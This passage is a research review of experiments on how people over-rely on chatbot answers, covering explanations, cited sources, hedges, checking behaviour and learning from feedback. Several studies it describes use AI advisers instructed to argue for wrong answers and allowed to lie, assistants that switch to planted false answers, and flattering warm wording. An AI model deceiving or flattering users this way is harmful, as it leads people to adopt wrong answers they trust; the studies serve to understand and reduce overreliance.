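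Showing readers arguments for both sides removed this harm. Compared with a single explanation, it raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the group averages imply that overall accuracy fell by about 6 points. Readers had to decide which argument was better, and ChatGPT could write a convincing one for the wrong side.

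The Theta experiment, which had more participants and used a newer model, confirms that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong answers. Its effect is much smaller than the one Si and colleagues found, partly because the two experiments made different comparisons. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the people without help saw no verdict from ChatGPT, so the fall from 49% to 35% combines the effect of the verdict with that of the reasons for it. Everyone in the Theta experiment saw an answer, so the fall in accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2% is the effect of the reasons alone.

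### Contradictions inside an explanation

Some explanations for wrong answers include information that contradicts the answer. Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million, or about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction like this, and none of the 12 explanations for right answers did.

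Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally on three questions and were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may come from the questions. Si and colleagues similarly found that when readers judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself.

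Even so, seven in ten participants accepted explanations that contradicted themselves within a single paragraph. Contradictions in longer or more technical answers are presumably harder to notice.

### Cited sources

Sources were the only addition in the Theta experiment that made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered it by 10 for wrong ones. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers that had sources, and 45 wrote that they had disagreed with Theta's answer when a source contradicted it.

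Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this protection, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back to 76.9%. It also raised agreement with right answers, so whether an explanation helps overall depends on how accurate the model is. If people's agreement rates stayed the same, sources alone would give higher accuracy when the model is right on fewer than about 57% of questions, and adding an explanation would give higher accuracy when it is right more often. Most current models would be well above 57% on most questions, but the explanation would still make their remaining errors harder to catch.

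These results depend on the quality of the links, and Theta's sources were a favourable case. Some participants treated the mere presence of sources as a reason to believe an answer, and more than half never opened one. Readers who trust links without opening them are reassured just as much by a link that contradicts the answer as by one that supports it. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of language models that search the web, 30.6% of the models' citations distorted the source.

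Evidence from medicine points to the same risk. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians relied more on a model when the sources it cited appeared to support its recommendation, even when the recommendation was wrong and no source could really have supported it. This result is only suggestive, because the analysis covers just 48 decisions and the researchers rated how well the citations seemed to support the advice instead of varying that support.

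Citations can help more when they lead straight to the relevant evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data-analysis chatbot whose citations opened a window with the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing the underlying code worked less well for incorrect claims, presumably because code is harder to read. The experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people adopted them.

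### Highlighting doubtful figures

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The tool cut the average time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On four easy comparisons, both groups chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

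In the last comparison, the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. In the search-engine group, 93% chose the correct car, compared with 47% of those using the model. All 27 people who received the wrong information from the model chose the wrong car, and all 24 who received the right information chose the right one. Nobody appears to have caught an error, so the 47% reflects how often people happened to phrase a query that the model answered correctly.

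The second experiment gave 120 people a tool based on the earlier GPT-3, which could report the probability it assigned to each piece of text it produced. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw each measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw only the red highlights. On the comparison where the model tended to err, participants' accuracy was 26% with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

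The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people in the two highlighting groups who opened with a full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on an easy task, and 15 of 31 did on the difficult task. People with plain text almost never asked again on either task.

The researchers designed the experiment so that asking again would help. They gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult task, so a red figure was usually wrong and a second query usually corrected it. Even so, about half the participants failed to follow up a red figure. In ordinary use, a model may assign high confidence to a false figure or repeat it when asked again.

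### Hedges in words

A chatbot can also express doubt in a sentence, and the exact wording strongly affects how often people rely on the answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 68% for the plain "I would answer it's", so even a phrase expressing some confidence can make people less likely to rely on an answer.

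In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and two co-authors tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All participants could search the web, and most also saw answers from a fictional AI system that was right on half the questions. In two groups, half the AI's answers carried a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but...").

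| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

People in the group without AI never saw the system's answers but still gave the same answer 58.4% of the time. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy, while general hedges had weaker, nonsignificant effects. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people overrelied less on wrong answers, though some overreliance remained.

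That is weak evidence for preferring first-person hedges. When the researchers compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, general hedges lowered agreement by about 14 points, which was significant, and first-person hedges lowered it by 6, which was not.

People also interpret statements of confidence differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean that 85% of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked. The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, some with a label, percentage or phrase expressing high or low confidence. On a five-point scale, people rated answers marked with high confidence as slightly more accurate (3.77) than those marked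 with low confidence (3.62), and the effect was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. The effect may have been so small partly because participants had no decision to make.

None of these experiments shows that highlighting works better than hedging in general. Highlighting has the advantage of showing readers which figure to check, whereas a hedge at the start casts doubt on the whole answer. The large gain that Spatharioti and colleagues found depended heavily on where the red marks fell. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

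The best evidence on where to place hedges comes from *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people worked with an AI system over a series of turns. When the researchers placed hedges only on incorrect turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns barely changed. When the system decided where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on incorrect turns. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the errors it hedged, and from 87% to 49% for the correct turns it hedged by mistake. Acceptance of the errors it didn't hedge rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as a reason to believe them. None of the differences with the system's own hedges was statistically significant, so they show only how badly placed hedges might do harm.

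### Why a feature has to differ between right and wrong answers

Suppose people accept 80% of answers that have a fluent explanation and 50% of answers that don't, and they can't otherwise tell right answers from wrong ones. The effect of the explanations then depends on whether they come more often with right or wrong answers.

| Right answers with an explanation | Wrong answers with an explanation | Right answers adopted | Wrong answers adopted |
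|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 20% | 77% | 56% |

If nine in ten answers of both kinds have an explanation, people adopt more of everything and get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Only when explanations are rarer on wrong answers does a gap open. If a feature changes adoption by *d* points and appears on a share *r* of right answers and *w* of wrong ones, then

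gap between adoption of right and wrong answers = d(r − w)

In the last row, this is 30 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 21 points. For a hedge, *d* is negative, so hedges help when they are more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

Contradictions in the Theta experiment occurred only in explanations of wrong answers, but in just a quarter of them. With *d* at about −14, *r* at 0 and *w* at 0.25, they widened the gap by only about 3.5 points.

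Fluent explanations are close to the middle row of the table because chatbots explain nearly every answer, right or wrong. Kim and colleagues trace this partly to training on human preferences, since people prefer longer and more detailed responses. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) links a conversational style to unwarranted trust. Right and wrong answers can both be written in that style, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. Stated confidence has the same problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models reported an average confidence of 94% whatever the quality of their explanations.

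Sources helped in the Theta experiment even though they appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. This is consistent with the rule, because the linked pages tended to agree with the right answers and disagree with the wrong ones. For someone who reads the page, the feature that matters is whether it supports the answer.

The hedges in the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues are another exception. The researchers assigned them to questions at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was right, yet participants' accuracy rose. This is probably because the AI was right only half the time, while people without it scored 74.2%. Almost anything that made participants rely on it less, or search for themselves, would have helped. With a very accurate model, random hedges would lower accuracy, as general wariness does, because most of the answers they led people to reject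 would be right.

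## Who checks when checking is possible, and what it changes

In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, more than half the participants never opened any of the sources that came with its answers. A link to a source helps someone reject a wrong answer only if they check the source and notice the error.

### From access to a caught error

A simple model shows how these steps combine. Let

- a be the share of wrong answers that people adopt when they don't check,
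- v the share of people who check when they can,
- q the share of errors that a check catches.

A share v of the people who would have adopted the wrong answer check it, and q of those checks succeed. The adoption rate with access is therefore

a(1 − vq)

Suppose 100 people each get a wrong answer, and 80 of them would adopt it if they didn't check. If half of people check, 40 of those 80 will check. If a check catches 60% of errors, 24 of those 40 notice the mistake, which leaves 56 people who adopt the answer. In the formula, a = 0.8, v = 0.5 and q = 0.6 give 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56. Adoption would fall to 0.32 if everyone checked, and to 0.40 if only half of people checked but every check caught the error.

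People who check probably differ in other ways from people who don't, though the formula assumes they are alike. Someone who doubts an answer is more likely to check it and also more likely to reject it without checking. Suppose the half who check would adopt 60% of wrong answers if they couldn't check, and the half who don't check adopt all of them. The average without checking is still 80%, but checking now lowers it only to 62%, because the people who adopt the most wrong answers don't check.

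This also means that comparing checkers with non-checkers can overstate the effect of checking. In that example, checkers adopt 24% of wrong answers and non-checkers adopt 100%, but 40 points of that 76-point gap would exist even if nobody checked anything.

Researchers rarely measure separately whether people doubt an AI's answer, try to verify it, succeed in verifying it and rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes these four steps in a review of research relevant to AI systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot or an employer's help tool. All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When people rely less on wrong answers in the studies that examine only reliance, the results don't show whether they checked more, checked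 better or became warier.

The review also describes a legal case in which being able to check did not protect a customer. Air Canada's chatbot gave the customer misleading information, although the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

### When a check is worth its cost

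Checking takes time and effort, so it isn't always worthwhile. A person who weighs the costs and benefits should check when

perceived probability of error × q × loss from adopting an error > cost of checking

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. It includes q because a check that misses the error prevents none of that loss.

Suppose a wrong answer would cost someone $50, a check catches 60% of errors, and the model is wrong on 10% of such questions. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.6 × $50 = $3, so someone who values the time and effort of checking at $1 should check. But if they believe the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the check seems to be worth 30 cents, which is less than $1, so they skip it. Misplaced confidence in a model can therefore stop even careful people from checking, and they then miss evidence that might have corrected their confidence.

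Lawyers are an extreme example. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI system made up, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026. A lawyer can lose a great deal by citing a fake case, and looking up a case takes little effort and will almost always expose one that doesn't exist. Under the cost rule, a lawyer would skip the search only if they thought a fake was very unlikely or didn't consider the possibility.

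The same rule makes it reasonable to leave many answers unchecked, such as a piece of film trivia from a model that is nearly always right. It also suggests two ways to encourage checking where it matters. One is to make checking easier, which is how Blanchard and colleagues explain the benefit of cited sources. The other is to correct people's estimate of the chance of error, which general warnings seem to do badly. The review covers a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail worked better and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

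People who doubt an answer don't always check it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study of 77 people who worked with a language model that included planted misinformation. The habits that marked the heaviest reliance included pasting in whole paragraphs and accepting false information after hesitating over it.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers when they could use anything on the web. They gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. An answer from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, with links to sources, appeared above the options. Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to the questions at random.

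A "Web Search" button opened Google results for the question. Participants could also ask the chatbot questions or visit any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension logged the addresses of the pages they opened.

| Action | At least once in six questions | On any one question |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the chatbot a message | 40% | 21–24% |
| Opened another AI tool or an AI search summary | 41% | 18–25% |
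| Opened any other web page | 68% | 54–56% |
| Did any of these | 87% | 69–73% |

Most participants checked either every answer or none. Of the 199, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. The other 54 checked some answers and not others. They were no more likely to open a page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open one when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but those judgments were poor and led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

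So v mostly reflected a mixture of people who nearly always checked and people who never did, rather than an average tendency. Better sources or faster searches can't help people who never check. The chatbot's own links also helped little, since they made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages participants opened.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of not checking. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open web pages or other AI tools, and more likely to keep messaging the chatbot that gave the answer. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

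The cost rule predicts this, since people with more trust should think an error is less likely. However, participants rated their trust after the task, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so part of the correlation could come from people who checked, found errors, and then lowered their ratings.

People who said they understood AI terms such as "token" and "transformer" didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found, which would raise q, or less inclined to believe the chatbot in the first place, which would lower a.

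The checking rates are probably higher than in everyday use. A tutorial had shown participants the search button, and most people who started the survey dropped out after learning that they had to install the extension. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who copied all six of the chatbot's answers and finished in under five minutes, which is a sensible way to remove inattentive participants but also removes the clearest cases of people who don't check. On the other hand, some participants may have searched in a separate window that the extension didn't log.

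Money can't explain why so many checked. The reward was 10p a question. Even if participants earned it only for right answers and knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a check that caught 60% of errors would earn them 3p on average, or about nine seconds' pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour. Participants must have wanted to be right for its own sake, or felt that the researchers expected them to search.

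Everyone in the experiment could search the web, so the results show that people still adopt wrong answers when they can check, but not how much being able to check helped them. Seeing an AI answer may also make people less likely to look elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues note that in the 2024 experiment on hedged medical answers, people who saw AI answers checked other sources less often than people who didn't.

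### When the source is on the same screen

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) made checking very easy in the experiment reported in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They asked 917 people nine questions each (8,253 in all) about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in videos on the same screen, which ran from under a minute to about four minutes, and participants could watch as much as they liked.

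One group had only the videos. The other two also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that can process video. One group's assistant tried to answer correctly throughout. The other's did so for two rounds of three questions, then gave plausible wrong answers in the last round. A participant who played more than half of the relevant segment counted as having watched it.

Without AI, people who skipped the relevant segment were less accurate than people who watched it, by 30 percentage points for short videos and 37 for long ones. The helpful assistant reduced these gaps to 5 and 8 points. When the assistant gave wrong answers, people who skipped the segment were right about 20% of the time, roughly 30 points below people who skipped it without AI. Among people who watched the segment, accuracy fell by 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones.

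Møller and colleagues also logged the order in which participants did things. Their counts show how often people who asked the assistant first then watched the segment that would confirm or contradict its answer. These are the figures for the last round:

| Assistant in the last round | Short videos | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 15% | 14% |
| Deceiving | 27% | 20% |

People checked more often when the assistant was wrong, so they evidently noticed that some of the false answers were odd. Still, about three quarters of people who had asked the deceiving assistant about a short video didn't watch the part that would have exposed the error. People checked even less often with long videos, which fits the rule that they check less when checking takes more effort, since the right moment takes longer to find. Yazan and colleagues found no difference in checking between right and wrong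 answers, perhaps because their wrong answers were common misconceptions.

Participants also relied more on the assistant over time. With the helpful assistant and short videos, the share of answers that people gave after consulting only the AI rose from 22% in the first round to 42% in the third. With long videos, it rose from 37% to 59%. The assistant was right more than 90% of the time in the first two rounds, before it started deceiving people, so participants probably thought errors were unlikely. Møller and colleagues stress that their results describe an assistant that becomes unreliable after being helpful, not one that misleads people from the start.

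Watching the segment protected people less than the small drops of 9 and 5 points suggest. About half of the people who watched it in the deceiving round never consulted the assistant, so they didn't see its wrong answer. If they were as accurate as people without AI, the drop among those who saw both the segment and the wrong answer was about twice as large, or 19 points for short videos and nearly 10 for long ones. Participants also chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways.

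Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, a helpful assistant or a deceptive one. People who are that sure of a false answer have no reason to spend more time on a video.

### Friendly wording and a button for checking

Yazan and colleagues also tested whether a friendly tone affects how people use an answer. Half the participants saw neutral answers, and half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional words. The friendly versions opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

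The tone had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but it did affect whether they agreed. The researchers' statistical models imply roughly the following agreement rates for a typical participant on a typical question:

| Chatbot's answer | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 75% | 85% |
| Wrong | 35% | 53% |

In Yazan and colleagues' models, the effect of warmth on agreement was almost as large for right answers as for wrong ones (0.66 compared with 0.72 on the models' scale). The effect was statistically significant for wrong answers and only just missed significance for right ones, and they conclude that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong. A simpler explanation is that warmth makes people agree more with whatever the chatbot tells them. But even this is tentative, because the effect was not significant when they analysed all the answers together.

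Warmth did not significantly lower accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so some people persuaded by the warm tone may otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. When the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to trust, only seven mentioned the tone, and four of those seven saw it as a reason for doubt.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a larger experiment that varied how conversational a chatbot was and gave some people a tool for checking it. The 477 participants believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each picked one prompt from a list and received false information in reply. One example was a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry's (2026) account for Penn State University, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers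 find*. People found such claims more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational.

Participants used one of four versions of the assistant. The first had no checking tool, and the second showed a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The third had an optional button that showed whether evidence supported the answer, and the fourth required people to press a similar button before continuing. Nearly half of the people with the optional button pressed it. According to McVerry, trust in the assistant fell only among people who pressed a button.

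Results from the optional button can't show that checking lowered trust, since people who already doubted the answer may have been the ones who pressed it. The compulsory button provides better evidence because people were randomly assigned to use it. It also makes people check who would never have done so by choice, and these people made up about a third of participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

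All the assistant's answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps people tell true claims from false ones. The researchers also measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would act on it.

The reason a conversational style makes claims more credible is not settled. In a conference abstract about an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone rather than something. In the journal version, they attributed it to people being less inclined to see the chatbot as a mechanical system that can't make subjective judgments.

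### How checks fail

Even people who check may not find the error. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Part of the explanation is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answer to each question from search results, choosing the most common misleading answer. On the plant question, the right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela. Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead, so someone who checked there would have found support for the mistake.

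These questions were unusually hard to check, but the same problem can occur outside the study. Chatbots that search the web can pick up an error from the same pages that a person would use to check their answers. Participants said they looked for agreement between sources, but sources can agree because they repeat the same mistake. Yazan and colleagues also cite a 2024 series of five experiments in which searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

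Experienced researchers have trouble checking answers too. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics use language models for tasks from their own research. The academics often couldn't tell where a claim had come from, and some answers misrepresented the sources they cited. ChatGPT and Perplexity listed more sources than their answers referred to, so people had to work out which source supported which claim. None of the participants who used Gemini tried its built-in function for double-checking answers.

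Asking a second AI system looked more promising in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where participants who opened more pages from other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers suggest such tools as another way to verify answers. But the result is a correlation, and two other findings make it doubtful that the second system caught the chatbot's errors.

The researchers separated differences between people from differences within each person's own answers. People who generally used other AI tools more were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual. If the tools were correcting mistakes, accuracy should have risen on those questions. The pattern fits better with the idea that people who consult several AI tools are also more careful or more skilled at finding information. The tools may still have helped, since people may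 have used them most on the questions they found hardest, which would hide a benefit.

Using other AI tools was also significantly related to accuracy only when the chatbot was right. A second system that confirms a right answer may stop someone from rejecting it, but that doesn't protect anyone from a wrong answer. To find out whether a second AI catches errors, researchers would have to choose at random who consults one.

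A check can also do harm when the checker makes mistakes. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Americans saw political headlines with fact-checks by ChatGPT. The model identified 90% of the false headlines as false, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT mislabelled them as false, and believed false headlines more when its fact-checks were inconclusive. When participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines.

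Current models are much better than the ChatGPT of that experiment, but the arithmetic behind its failure still applies. Suppose a chatbot is right on 90% of questions, and a checker catches 60% of its errors but also rejects 15% of its right answers. Among 1,000 answers, the checker catches 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly rejects 135 of the 900 right answers. Someone who discards every rejected answer loses more than twice as many right answers as wrong ones. If f is the share of right answers that the checker rejects and e is the chatbot's error rate, discarding rejected answers removes more errors than right answers only when

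eq > (1 − e)f

In the example, f would have to be below about 7%. The more accurate the chatbot is, the lower the checker's false alarm rate has to be. People can avoid much of this loss by treating a rejection as a reason to look further, though checking then takes more work.

Later work suggests that people can judge news better while using AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether headline-image pairs were real or fake and discussing their judgments with an AI system. Their performance improved by an average of 21% during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse when judging new items without help.

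The sample is small, and boredom or harder items could also cause a decline over a month. If the AI caused it, people who use AI to check claims may become worse at checking them on their own. That would matter most when the AI checker is wrong, because they would have only their own judgment to catch the error.

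## Whether people learn that a model is unreliable

People who don't check an answer sometimes find out later that it was wrong. If they learn from these errors, they should rely less on a model that keeps making them. Jones and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments in which people dealt with the same adviser five times.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool (it falls). The instructions warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers assigned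 it an option to defend and allowed it to lie in doing so.

The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A *helpful* adviser argued for the right answer in all four, a *mixed* one in two, and an *unhelpful* one in none. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, so anyone who adopted the adviser's answer had changed their mind.

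| Experiment | People | Told the right answer each time | Switched: helpful | Switched: mixed | Switched: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3, one-line hint | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
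| 4, model as adviser | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human as adviser | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### With and without feedback

In Experiment 1, undergraduates learned the right answer after each conversation. They had been unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21 out of 100, and the adviser was right about it half the time. People switched to the helpful adviser's answer significantly more often than to the unhelpful adviser's. The differences between helpful and mixed advisers (p = 0.086) and between mixed and unhelpful advisers (p = 0.081) were not significant. However, people's confidence moved significantly further toward the helpful adviser's answer than toward the mixed adviser's.

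After feedback showed that the unhelpful adviser had made four errors in a row, 61% of people still switched to its answer. Some would have switched anyway because they had been close to guessing. The researchers put the chance rate at about 40%. The same people rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many followed advice they said they distrusted.

Experiment 2 removed the feedback, and there was then no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four and one that had been right every time. Participants estimated that the accurate adviser had made fewer errors, but they didn't act on this.

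The first two experiments took place at different times, so Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. It varied only feedback, whereas Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with payment. It was also a harder test of persuasion, because the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was from a correct answer to a wrong one.

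With feedback, 67% of people gave up their correct answer after advice from the helpful adviser, and 21% did after advice from the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

People who learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Feedback reduced the rate at which people gave up a correct answer from 48% to 21% with the bad adviser, but raised it from 38% to 67% with the good one. Averaged over the two advisers, the rate was about the same with feedback (44%) as without it (43%).

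Relying more on an adviser with a perfect record is still sensible, because it will usually be right the next time too. The experiment made the adviser fail right after it had built that record. But chatbot users are often in a similar position. If a model errs on 5% of questions, about 81% of its users would see it answer their first four questions correctly, and some of them would then get a wrong answer.

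### One-line hints

About half the people in Experiment 3 had no conversation and just saw one line from "The LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct answer, with no reasons. Of them, 17% switched, compared with 42% of people who had a conversation.

With feedback, the adviser's record also mattered for hints. Based on the rounded percentages, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations and about five with hints, a difference that was not significant in the preregistered test. On a secondary measure, the change in confidence, the record had about twice the effect in conversations (37 points, compared with 18 for hints), but this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). Much of what people learned may therefore have been simply whether the source tends to be right, which they could learn without any rapport.

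### Why reliance starts high and falls

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see errors. In Experiment 4, 83% of people who disagreed with the model in their first conversation adopted its answer, even though it had no track record yet.

A standard model of learning shows why errors should then matter more than successes. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people should revise their beliefs about an AI system. Suppose someone expects the system to be right with probability p₀ and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on S earlier answers. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the belief should be

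(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

With p₀ = 0.8 and S = 10, four right answers raise the belief from 80% to 86%, while four wrong ones lower it to 57%, because someone who already expects right answers learns little from getting them. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, similarly found that people form an opinion of a human adviser quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

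Some of Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people can also come to rely more on a helpful adviser. In Experiment 3, people with a helpful adviser switched much more often when feedback confirmed its record (67%) than when it didn't (38%). In Experiment 4, reliance on a helpful model rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the rise was not significant in the preregistered test. However, the model was right more often in the first conversations than in the last. An exploratory comparison that largely corrected for this found a rise from 74% to 90%, although the evidence weakened when the researchers used a broader set of first conversations. Reliance probably fails to rise on questions people are unsure about because it is already near its maximum.

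In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, people also usually reported no change of belief. The 240 participants each made 30 decisions with an AI system's help. After each decision, they learned whether the system had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate stayed the same in 67.3% of cases. People were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and when they did, the changes were on average close to the benchmark.

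People may have learned something even if their estimate doesn't change. In the example above, one right answer should raise the belief from 80% to just under 82%, a change that many people would round away. One wrong answer should lower it to about 73%, which is harder to overlook.

People can learn from feedback and still benefit less from advice than they could. In an experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants could learn how good each of several advisers was only from feedback. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51% on average, but ideal use of the same advice would have raised it further.

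### Language models and human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. The 263 people receiving advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. They ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time, across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported their first answer.

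Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to the model, 94% guessed that it was an AI. Those who talked to a human were split almost evenly between guessing human and AI, and their guess made no significant difference to how often they switched. The model's advantage therefore probably came from what it wrote. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans.

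A good record also increased switching more when the adviser was a model than when it was a person. People switched their answers 90% of the time for a helpful model and 55% of the time for one with a mixed record. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People who hear an explanation like that may not trust the adviser more after learning that the answer was right. The advisers were ordinary participants assigned positions at random, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a lawyer.

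People also learned little from feedback about why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, the unhelpful model had been instructed to mislead people, but they rated that explanation (5.9 out of 7) about as likely as honest mistakes (5.7). Someone who mistakes deception for error might keep using the model for questions that seem easy enough for it to get right.

### When true claims had an advantage

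People might notice a bad adviser without feedback if false claims were harder to argue for than true ones. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 first and last conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant. The model persuaded the participant 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

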